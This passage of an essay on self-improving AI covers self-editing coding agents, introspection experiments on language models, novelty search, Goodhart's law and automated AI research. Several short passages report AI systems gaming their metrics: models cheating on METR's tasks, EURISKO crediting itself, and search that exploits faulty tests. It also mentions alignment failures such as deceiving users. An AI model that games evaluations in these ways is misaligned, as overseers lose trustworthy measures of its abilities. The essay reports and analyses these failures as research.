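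Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work between people and the agent, for example by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. An agent with full control could get stuck in a loop where it learns nothing, or drift away from what people want.

### Improving an agent by reading its code

A more recent experiment tested how far an agent can get by examining itself without any scores. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE, short for "Explore-then-Integrate". As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can change its scaffold but not its language model. Unlike that system, ELITE never measures how many problems a new version can solve. One generation goes as follows:

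1. The language model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness in the code.
2. The agent carries out each proposal separately, starting from the same parent, which produces seven different children.
3. An ordinary program checks that each child's code compiles, that its tools load and that it changed only permitted files. It discards the children that fail.
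4. The agent compares the remaining changes, looking for ones that complement, duplicate or conflict with each other, and for ones that are incomplete or too complicated.
5. It rewrites the parent to include a compatible selection. If the result passes a stricter check, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

In one generation, the comparison led to a version that combined two fixes to the agent's tool for running commands. The tool didn't report whether a command had failed, and it timed out when a command produced a lot of output. One child had fixed the first fault and another had fixed the second. In a test with a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the combined version returned every line and the correct error code.

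Ren and colleagues ran ELITE for ten generations and compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages of three runs, on 60 problems from SWE-bench Pro and 50 from each of the other sets.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Problems attempted during the search | Hours |
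|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |

ELITE came within three points of the other two systems on SWE-bench Pro, although they had used those same 60 problems to guide their search and ELITE had not. On the two sets that none of the systems had used, only ELITE improved much. This suggests the other two had partly adapted to the problems that guided their search. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro (45.6% against 50.0% and 48.3%) but was again ahead on the other two sets. The time savings are less certain, because the systems ran different numbers of jobs in parallel.

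Most of the gain may have come from fixing faults that were easy to find. When Ren and colleagues later tested the seven children from the first successful generation of one run, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from 60.0% for their parent. If six different changes each produce most of the total gain, the starting agent probably had weaknesses that any competent programmer would have spotted. To see whether the method also worked on a better design, they tried it on mini-swe-agent, an established scaffold, with the model Claude Opus 5.5. In a single run, the score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 83.3%, or from 43 solved problems to 50.

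The agent could not reliably improve itself by reading its code alone. In the run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, two of the five accepted changes made the agent worse, and ELITE could not detect this. The seventh child in the first successful generation scored only 3.3%, although its change had also been proposed as an improvement. When the researchers removed the checks in steps 3 and 5, the final scores fell to 59.4%, 51.3% and 45.3%, no better than the starting agent's on any of the three sets. The agent's reasoning about its code was therefore useful only in combination with a program that ran parts of that code.

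Scores still helped when the aim was to do well on a particular test. In another version, the system tried all seven children on 30 SWE-bench Pro problems in each generation and kept the best one. This version reached 91.7% on that benchmark, the highest result, but did worse than ELITE on the other two. It was also run only once.

ELITE is the best evidence here that knowing how a program works can replace much of the testing. But it is doubtful that this counts as self-knowledge. The language model reads the scaffold as it would any other program and does not need to recognise the code as its own. The same steps would presumably improve another agent's scaffold. The files it reads also don't include the language model's weights, which account for most of the agent's ability.

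### Can a language model report on its own internal states?

A language model could know its own workings directly only through introspection, and conversation is a poor test of introspection. Models learn from text in which people describe their thoughts, so they can produce convincing descriptions of their own workings whether or not these are true. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports changed too.

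The method, called concept injection, works on activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while it processes text. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. The difference is a pattern that represents capitals. He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed one related to loudness or shouting.

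The form of the question matters because, if Lindsey had injected "love" and asked the model what it was thinking about, it might have answered "love" simply because the injection made that word more likely. Reporting that something unusual is present, and only when it is, takes an extra step. The model also reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred it from its own words.

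Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey chose the best layer of the network and the best strength. The other models he tested did worse. He stresses that the models usually failed, and that even in a successful trial the model may be inventing the details. He also had no direct evidence that the model formed a representation of its own state rather than reacting to it in some simpler way.

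A self-modifying agent might need to tell its own actions from somebody else's, and another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing that. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on the text.

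Later work reproduced the detection of injected concepts in models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) pays particular attention to false alarms, because a model that always answers yes would detect every injection. These are the results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters:

| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
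|---|---|---|
| Before it was trained as an assistant | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After that training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After that training, with refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The first version detected nothing, even though it seems to do best. As the last column shows, it gave the same answer about as often with an injection as without one. The trained assistant detected few injections but raised no false alarms. In the third version, the researchers removed a pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests. Detection rose sharply and false alarms rose much less, which suggests that training a model to deny having thoughts also hides some of its ability to detect changes.

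In experiments on another model, OLMo, the ability came from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training only on good answers didn't produce it. This makes it unlikely that the models simply copied the ability from human descriptions of introspection.

The researchers also traced part of the mechanism in Gemma. Some features in the layers after the injection respond to many kinds of unusual patterns and suppress later features that normally make the model answer no. Naming the injected concept depends largely on a separate mechanism. This is real access to an internal state, but it looks more like detection of unusual activity than general knowledge of how the model works. It also depends on the situation, since Gemma gave false reports when the researchers asked it to write a story about an AI describing its internal state.

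Neither study asked a model to improve itself. The agents that do rewrite themselves rely on code, test results and notes, all outside the language model. Better introspection might still help them. For instance, a model that could tell what it knows from what it is guessing could choose its training problems accordingly. But introspection that succeeds 20% of the time under ideal conditions would be a poor guide.

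### Does self-modification need conscious experience?

Lindsey's experiments measure whether a model's report depends on an internal state. He writes that they do not address whether models have subjective experience. People can accept the 20% figure whether or not they think the model feels something when it detects an injection.

Samuel's program is still the best evidence that self-modification doesn't need conscious experience. Its learning routine adjusted 16 weights on an IBM 704 and made the program play better, though hardly anyone would claim that the routine experienced anything. The same argument applies to the checkers networks that evolved through random changes and tournaments. Experience may still help with some kinds of change. In people, it is hard to separate from the abilities that accompany it, such as noticing a mistake and caring about it.

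A program can make the same changes, and perform as well afterwards, whether or not we say it has a self. A critic could still reserve the word "self" for things with experience, and conclude that a program without experience can't really improve itself. Turing answered similar objections in 1950. He observed that many claims about what machines can't do are disguised versions of the argument from consciousness, and that explaining how a machine does something rarely impresses such critics, because they find any mechanical method "rather base".

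## Does improvement without end need more than a metric?

A fixed metric was enough for Samuel's program to overtake its author and for AlphaZero to beat Stockfish. Endless improvement is harder because the metric has to reward changes that help only much later, and distinguish better versions from worse ones however good the program becomes. Critics argue that no fixed metric can do this, and some conclude that endless improvement needs imagination.

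### A score that points the wrong way

Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the term deception for a score that leads a search away from its goal. Their example in *Abandoning Objectives* is a Chinese finger trap, which grips your fingers if you pull them apart, so you get free by first pushing them together. A score for the distance between your fingers would reward pulling them apart, which is the wrong action.

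They tested the idea by evolving small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze in a limited time. One version of the search scored each network by where the robot finished:

score = constant − distance to the goal

This distance is measured in a straight line, ignoring the walls. If a dead end stops 20 units short of the goal and the only open route first leads 150 units away from the goal, a robot stuck in the dead end scores far higher than one that has started along the open route. The search therefore keeps selecting robots that drive into the dead end.

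Another version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. It compared a robot's final position with the *k* nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones that had been unusual in their time:

novelty = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₖ²)/*k*

The *d* terms are the distances to those positions. With *k* = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. One that finishes 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbours, in an empty part of the maze, scores about 122. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal, but used the result only as a stopping condition.

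A control version chose parents at random. The three searches had the same settings otherwise, and each had 40 runs on each maze.

| How the search chose parents | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| At random | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, and goal-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, goal-based search did no better than choosing parents at random.

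Lehman and Stanley got a similar but smaller effect with a simulated two-legged robot. The robot walked 4.0 metres on average when the search rewarded novelty, and 2.9 metres when the search rewarded distance. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as possible. Once novelty search has produced several ways of falling over, a robot has to stay upright to do anything new.

Later experiments support the maze result. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-based search failed in all 100 runs, novelty search succeeded in 48, and a method that rewarded departures from the trend of earlier generations succeeded in 67. *BEACON* (2024) describes a form of novelty search that needs fewer trials. This was the only method tested that solved another deceptive maze every time.

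A milder case came up when the hyperagents wrote rewards for raising a robot's body. Zhang and colleagues report that a reward that measured height directly scored 0.348, slightly less than the hyperagents' median of 0.372. The robot nearly always learned to jump when trained with the hyperagents' rewards, but often just stood as tall as it could when trained with those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine.

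### When novelty fails

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. Robots could now wander into empty space, where they could keep reaching new places without getting better at navigating the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-based search in 2. Novelty search had worked in the closed maze partly because the walls left robots few new places to go except further through the maze.

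One remedy is to require a minimum standard before novelty counts. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a search that evolves scoring programs to guide an optimiser. These programs can compete on novelty only after they have led to good enough solutions. A program can therefore invent its own intermediate metrics, but in this system a fixed outer metric still determines which are useful.

The designer of a novelty search also has to decide which differences count as new. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their final positions. When they instead compared them only by distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in different places as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, point out that this choice requires prior knowledge of which features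 of behaviour affect success, although not of how they affect it. The designer therefore has the goal in mind when choosing the features, even though the search doesn't reward progress towards it.

Novelty may also matter less when a language model proposes the changes. According to *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), models that produced more novel solutions did not get better results. Beyond a model's initial ability, the best predictor of its results was how often it found an improvement, even a small one. Perhaps the tasks were less deceptive than the hard maze, or the models' training already helped them avoid many dead ends.

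The maze experiments therefore show that always keeping whatever scores higher on the final goal can fail. They don't show that a search needs imagination. A program can compute novelty, and the search that selected for it didn't look ahead any more than the one that got stuck. The Darwin Gödel Machine addresses the same problem more cautiously, by keeping some lower-scoring versions in its archive.

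### What happens after perfect play?

An archive can't help a program that already has the highest possible score on its metric. Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a perfect player will always draw against a copy of itself. The number of games won can still reveal a change that makes the player worse, but no change can make it better, and the metric doesn't reward learning chess or investigating why some endings are draws.

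People who want programs to continue past such a point call this aim open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if, however much the observer has already seen, later products eventually become harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes a given later one easier to predict.

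Suppose an observer studies successive versions of a checkers player and tries to predict their moves. This table gives invented figures for the share of moves the observer gets wrong:

| Versions the observer has studied | Errors on version 20 | Errors on version 30 | Errors on version 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| 1 to 15 | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The errors increase across each row, so the player keeps doing new things. They decrease down each column, so studying the player helps. If this pattern continues indefinitely, the player is open-ended for this observer.

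Now suppose the player becomes perfect at version 20 and stops changing. The observer makes the same number of errors on versions 30 and 40 as on version 20, so the player is no longer novel. It could vary its games by choosing at random among moves that keep the draw, but an observer who had worked out this rule would learn nothing from further games. A player that moved entirely at random would fail on learnability from the start.

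The answer depends on the observer. A club player could study the perfect player's games for decades and still find new ideas in them. But checkers has a finite number of positions, so an observer with enough memory would eventually run out of things to learn. Hughes and colleagues say the definition becomes objective once someone chooses an observer, but they leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree about which systems are open-ended.

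Researchers also use "open-ended" more loosely. Yu and colleagues apply it to their search for better optimisers, although the search evaluates every candidate with a fixed score. The search would have nothing left to improve if it found an optimiser with a perfect score on every problem.

If a metric has no maximum, a program can easily raise its score forever, but this guarantees neither novelty nor value. For example, a program scored on the number of true statements it has proved could print 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 and so on. Its score would never stop rising, though a reader would see the pattern after a few lines.

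A better answer is to use opponents that improve. In self-play, each gain makes the next game harder, so the standard rises without anyone having to revise it. But Lehman and Stanley list several ways these arms races stall. Both sides may settle into mediocre play or cycle through the same strategies, or one may get so far ahead that the other learns nothing from losing. Even an ideal arms race is limited by its game, and in checkers it ends once both players play perfectly.

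To keep improving, the program would need a new game. According to Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), Hughes described this in a talk that year as defining problems as well as solving them. A program can easily generate games by changing the rules at random, but most would be trivial or unplayable, so it also needs a way to choose among them.

### What happens when a program pushes hard on a metric?

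A metric can also fail long before a program maximizes it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means, more generally, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it or a program is designed to do so.

Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose a program keeps whichever candidate scores highest. A candidate's score normally equals its true quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, but about one candidate in 1,000 exploits a fault in the test and scores 200, although its true quality is 0.

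| Candidates tested | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92 | 90 |
| 100 | 109 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 163 | 37 |
| 5,000 | 199 | 1 |

The program will probably never find a candidate that exploits the fault if it tries 10, but it almost certainly will if it tries 5,000. It then selects that candidate over all the legitimate ones, and the score improves at each step while the result becomes worthless.

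Cheating by models has made some measurements of their abilities hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours, if cheated tasks counted as failures, to more than 270 hours, if they counted as successes. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

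Goodhart's law doesn't apply equally to every metric. The purpose of a checkers player is to win, so a program that wins more games within the rules has done what its author wanted. A proof checker similarly tests what a mathematician needs from a proof, as long as the checker has no bugs. Problems arise when a metric only stands in for the goal. Samuel's program could have made its scores agree by giving every position the same score, and one of EURISKO's heuristics assigned itself credit for discoveries.

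When people catch a program exploiting a score that stands in for their real goal, they can fix the score, as Samuel and Lenat both did. They could recognise the exploit only because they knew what the score was for. A program that has only the score can't make this fix, because the score gives it no sign that anything is wrong. It would need other evidence of the score's purpose, such as a second test or a person's judgement. The objection is therefore partly right, although what the program lacks is knowledge of what people want rather than imagination.

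### Deutsch's argument about explanations

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that some goals can't be turned into a score, but that a computer could still be creative. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he argues that the laws of physics allow an artificial mind, but that people lack an account of how minds create new explanations.

He compares two programming jobs. A programmer who has to convert temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit can check the program against a list of correct answers. Now suppose the program has to produce a new explanation of dark matter. If you give the programmer a list of acceptable explanations, none of them is new, because you had to think of them to write the list. If you don't, the programmer can't check the program's output this way.

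The argument is strongest against a specification that lists the acceptable answers. A specification can also be a test, and as Ashby argued, a test can recognise an answer nobody has thought of. A proof checker accepts a valid proof that no person has seen, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator picked out its new matrix multiplication methods.

But explanations are harder to recognise than proofs. A table giving the correct outcome of every checkers position would get a perfect score if the metric were the share of outcomes predicted correctly, but it wouldn't explain why one side wins. A few principles that did explain this could not score higher. A penalty for length would favour the principles, since good explanations are often much shorter than the facts they cover, but a short formula can also predict well without explaining anything.

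By Deutsch's standard, a good explanation is hard to vary. One Greek myth attributes winter to Persephone's return to the underworld, but a different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. Explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis allows no such substitution, and it correctly implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. To turn this standard into a score, a program would have to invent variants of an explanation and judge whether each still worked. A language model could attempt this, but its judgement would be another stand-in for the quality of the explanation. Deutsch has therefore identified something that nobody knows how to score reliably, but he hasn't proved that scoring it is impossible.

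Scientists have made progress for centuries by proposing explanations and criticising one another's, though they can't write down a formula for a good explanation either. John Storrs Hall used that fact to defend self-improving machines.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Some AI researchers call the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thought they had a fair case. For half a century, programs that learned had either stayed within a narrow area or, like AM and EURISKO, stopped making progress. Animals learn too, but chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level artificial intelligence, and no person has improved without limit.

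The critics also argue, on more theoretical grounds, that any learner fast enough to be useful is too narrow to improve forever. Every learner has to favour some conclusions before it sees the evidence, a preference known as its inductive bias. A checkers program that assumes mobility always has the same weight learns that weight quickly, but can never discover that mobility matters only late in the game. A program with fewer assumptions could discover this, but would need many more games.

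One of Hall's replies comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It will eventually pick up any pattern that a computer could generate. No computer can do the full calculation, but programs can approximate it more and more closely, so Hall concluded that no theorem can impose a fixed ceiling. This result is about prediction with unlimited time, so it doesn't show that a real program could keep finding improvements to its own code before it ran out of computing resources.

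Hall found the example of science most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory, dies, and may get stuck in one way of thinking. The scientific community can try many ways of thinking at once and eventually adopt one that most of its members had rejected, as it did with Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Hall saw no upper limit to what such a community can learn. He argued that if people can build one machine as capable as a human researcher, they can build a community of them.

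This is a good answer to the argument from inductive bias, because the community searches among biases that would limit any one member. But Hall went too far in concluding that unlimited learning is possible. A few centuries of scientific progress may show that improvement can continue for a very long time, but they don't prove that it has no limit. His example also supports the objection to fixed metrics, because scientists have changed their minds about what counts as good evidence and which problems deserve attention, and no single score determined those changes.

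### Natural selection had no imagination

Natural selection is the best counterexample to the claim that long-running innovation needs imagination. It produced eyes, wings and human brains, even though mutations occur without regard to whether they will be useful and nothing in the process plans ahead.

It is harder to say whether natural selection follows a metric. Organisms that leave more descendants become more common, which resembles selection by a score. But the number of descendants depends on climate, food, predators and competitors, which keep changing, partly because other organisms evolve. Lehman and Stanley suggest viewing evolution as a process that finds many different ways to meet one minimum requirement, reproduction. They acknowledge there is no evidence that evolution explicitly searches for novelty.

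Complexity may increase even without selection for it. Stephen Jay Gould and some other biologists have argued that the most complex organisms become more complex largely because life began near the minimum possible complexity. Suppose a thousand lineages start at that minimum. At each step, every lineage moves up or down one level with equal probability, except that those at the minimum can only move up. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about eight levels above the minimum, though there was no selection for complexity. This view remains controversial, and drift alone doesn't explain why an eye works so well.

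Reproduction and mutation are not enough to guarantee endless innovation. In the 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for resources. Parasites evolved, and then programs that were immune to them. But eventually little new appeared in Tierra or similar artificial worlds. Many researchers concluded that the worlds were too simple.

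Hall compared AM with evolution, which also builds new structures out of old ones. Each addition increases the number of possible next steps, so if evolution had the same limits as AM, it should have stalled with single-celled life. Since it didn't, Hall inferred that evolution has some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex. He couldn't identify it, but he thought programmers might be able to copy it.

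Evolution also had nearly four billion years and vast populations, far more than any self-modifying program has had. It shows that a process without imagination can keep innovating for billions of years, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a particular program with a small budget and a fixed test.

### Who decides what is interesting?

Most of what a search for novelty could find would interest no one. Lehman and Stanley's search could have continued long after a robot reached the goal, by evolving others that stopped at slightly different points in the maze. They admit that a human observer would find the results underwhelming.

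In 2023 Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune proposed getting this missing judgement from a language model. Their system, OMNI, chooses practice tasks on which a learning agent is making progress, which excludes those that are too easy or impossible. That still leaves countless minor variations, such as collecting four pieces of wood, then five, once the agent can collect three. OMNI therefore also uses a language model to judge which tasks would be interesting, given what the agent can already do. In a successor, OMNI-EPIC, language models also write the code for new tasks and their simulated worlds. This gives a program a way to move on to a new game when it has mastered the old one.

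Other systems make novelty part of an ordinary score. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, rank coding agents as potential parents by

score = performance × √novelty

An agent's novelty depends on how much the set of test problems it solves differs from the sets that the most similar agents solve. Suppose agent A solves 60% of the problems and has a novelty of 0.04, while agent B solves 40% and has a novelty of 0.16. Multiplying the fraction solved by the square root of novelty gives A a score of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and B a score of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so B ranks higher although it solves fewer problems.

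Their best agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents also shared their experience, so the comparison doesn't show how much the novelty term contributed. This kind of novelty exists only within the chosen problems, so an agent that learned to do something none of them tested would get no credit for it.

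These systems show that a program can act on a judgement of what is interesting. They add that judgement to the metric because performance alone was not enough. In OMNI, the judgement comes largely from people, since the language model learned what people find interesting from their writing.

Using a model to judge what is interesting has weaknesses. The model only approximates human judgement, so a program that searches hard enough for tasks the model rates highly will find some that it overrates. The model may also undervalue ideas that people don't yet appreciate. One trained on Go commentary from before 2016 might well have rated AlphaGo's move 37 a mistake. Retraining it would help, but only after someone had recognised that the move was good. In Go, the result of the game eventually settles such a question, but there is no equivalent result for a new style of painting or a new branch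 of mathematics.

Hughes and colleagues' definition allows a system to be its own observer, which would remove the need for a human judge. But such a system could keep classifying its old work as new because it had forgotten it. If a checkers player cycles through 100 styles and remembers only the last 50, each style will seem new when it returns. An outside observer with a longer memory would see that the player had stopped making progress after the first cycle.

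## Can AI systems now supply the new ideas in AI research?

AI systems can supply useful ideas in AI research when somebody has chosen the problem and a way to score the answers. They do much worse when they have to decide what counts as a good answer, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they can choose problems worth studying.

AlphaEvolve and the self-editing agents improved programs, but people picked the goals and the tests. A system that took over all of AI research would have to pick those as well. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues divide this remaining work into choosing what is worth evaluating and then checking whether the results are good. Better evaluators can help with the checking.

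If a researcher asks an AI system to make a checkers program's look-ahead search run faster, timing the search is enough to score each attempt. If the researcher asks why the program plays endings badly, the system has to decide what to measure, which explanations to try, and when it has found one worth reporting. If nobody asks it anything, it also has to decide whether endings are worth studying.

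### Research with a score

Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

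These are Anthropic's own figures for its own models, and the company warns against reading them as real-world training speedups. The gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Code that wastes 98% of its running time can be made 50 times as fast, while code that engineers have already tuned may have only a few percent left to gain, as with AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

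In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let language models propose any change to two training procedures. An automatic system wrote the code for each idea, ran the experiment and returned the score, and the models used the results to propose more ideas.

| Task | Starting method | Best found by the models | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve mathematics problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% | 68.8% |
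| Train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the mathematics task, the human result came from the best student in a Stanford class. The winning model dropped two standard parts of the training method and then carefully tuned the settings. On the other task, the human record came from a public leaderboard and was more than nine times as fast as the models' best. That gap may have closed since. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat the company's human baseline at training a similar model.

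Training can also make a model better at this kind of work. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained a model to draft, improve, debug and combine machine learning programs. The training depended on 5,758 tasks that a computer could score. On separate tasks from data science competitions, the model's average rate of medal-winning results rose from 39% to 61% with the same search program. The self-editing agents had left their language model unchanged, whereas this training improved the model that proposes the changes.

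### Twenty-eight researchers and a search

A search can produce good methods without any original ideas, so it helps to compare its methods with human ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out partly at Anthropic, makes this comparison. An alignment failure is model behavior that goes against the developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes.

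Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. For each benchmark, the system calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (score − starting score)/(1 − starting score)

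A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The system then took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. Results of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above 0.

The 28 human participants had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea for the same benchmarks, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents surpassed the human ideas after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

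The contest was uneven, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and the measurement noise had a standard deviation of two points, the top scorer would appear about five points better than it was. The agents also had little to beat on three of the seven failures, where no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities.

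A second experiment tested whether the agents needed a person to choose their starting point. The researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one. The two groups reached similar scores, so the agents apparently didn't need that help on these tasks.

The agents did need other people's research. Every run began with a literature review, and when the researchers removed it from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. On the tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach that built on an earlier paper, so human ideas shaped even the runs that started without one.

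The agents could be more original when the researchers required it. In two further runs, the agents could submit a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning methods scored 64 and 66 for novelty, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas on the same failures, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test using simulated conversations, one of the novel methods did much better than the ordinary winner and the other did worse, so requiring novelty didn't reliably produce a better method.

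People had also chosen which ten failures to study and which benchmarks would represent them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the agents have no target when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to write one idea each on a topic in language processing. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics, put all the ideas into the same style, and gave them to 79 expert reviewers without saying who had written which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Their overall scores did not differ significantly.

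The people probably did not submit their best ideas. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on. The model wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic for a ranking program to choose from, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the more important question of whether the ideas would work. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human-written or machine-written idea to carry out. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

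| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas lost their whole advantage. Their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, which shows that experts had overrated the model's ideas. The final scores favour the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

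Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may have better ideas. The warning about ratings still applies, because a language model can make a proposal sound original and exciting whether or not it will work. Excitement ratings for the model's ideas before the experiment were moderately negatively correlated with the ratings afterwards.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested newer models on questions for which nobody had supplied a score. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question, and the original authors, who had worked on that question for months, graded its answer as if reviewing for the conference.

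One question was about the personas that language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the nature of the data reaching a certain kind of model. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and computers for running experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the project's collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

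The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the agents' first hypotheses, which they found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark in any category.

The agents failed after their first ideas ran into problems. The agent working on changed data tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It had about 110 hours left to design a stronger test or a new approach, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five.

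The agents could send their drafts to another AI agent for review, and it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, mixed in with minor ones. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

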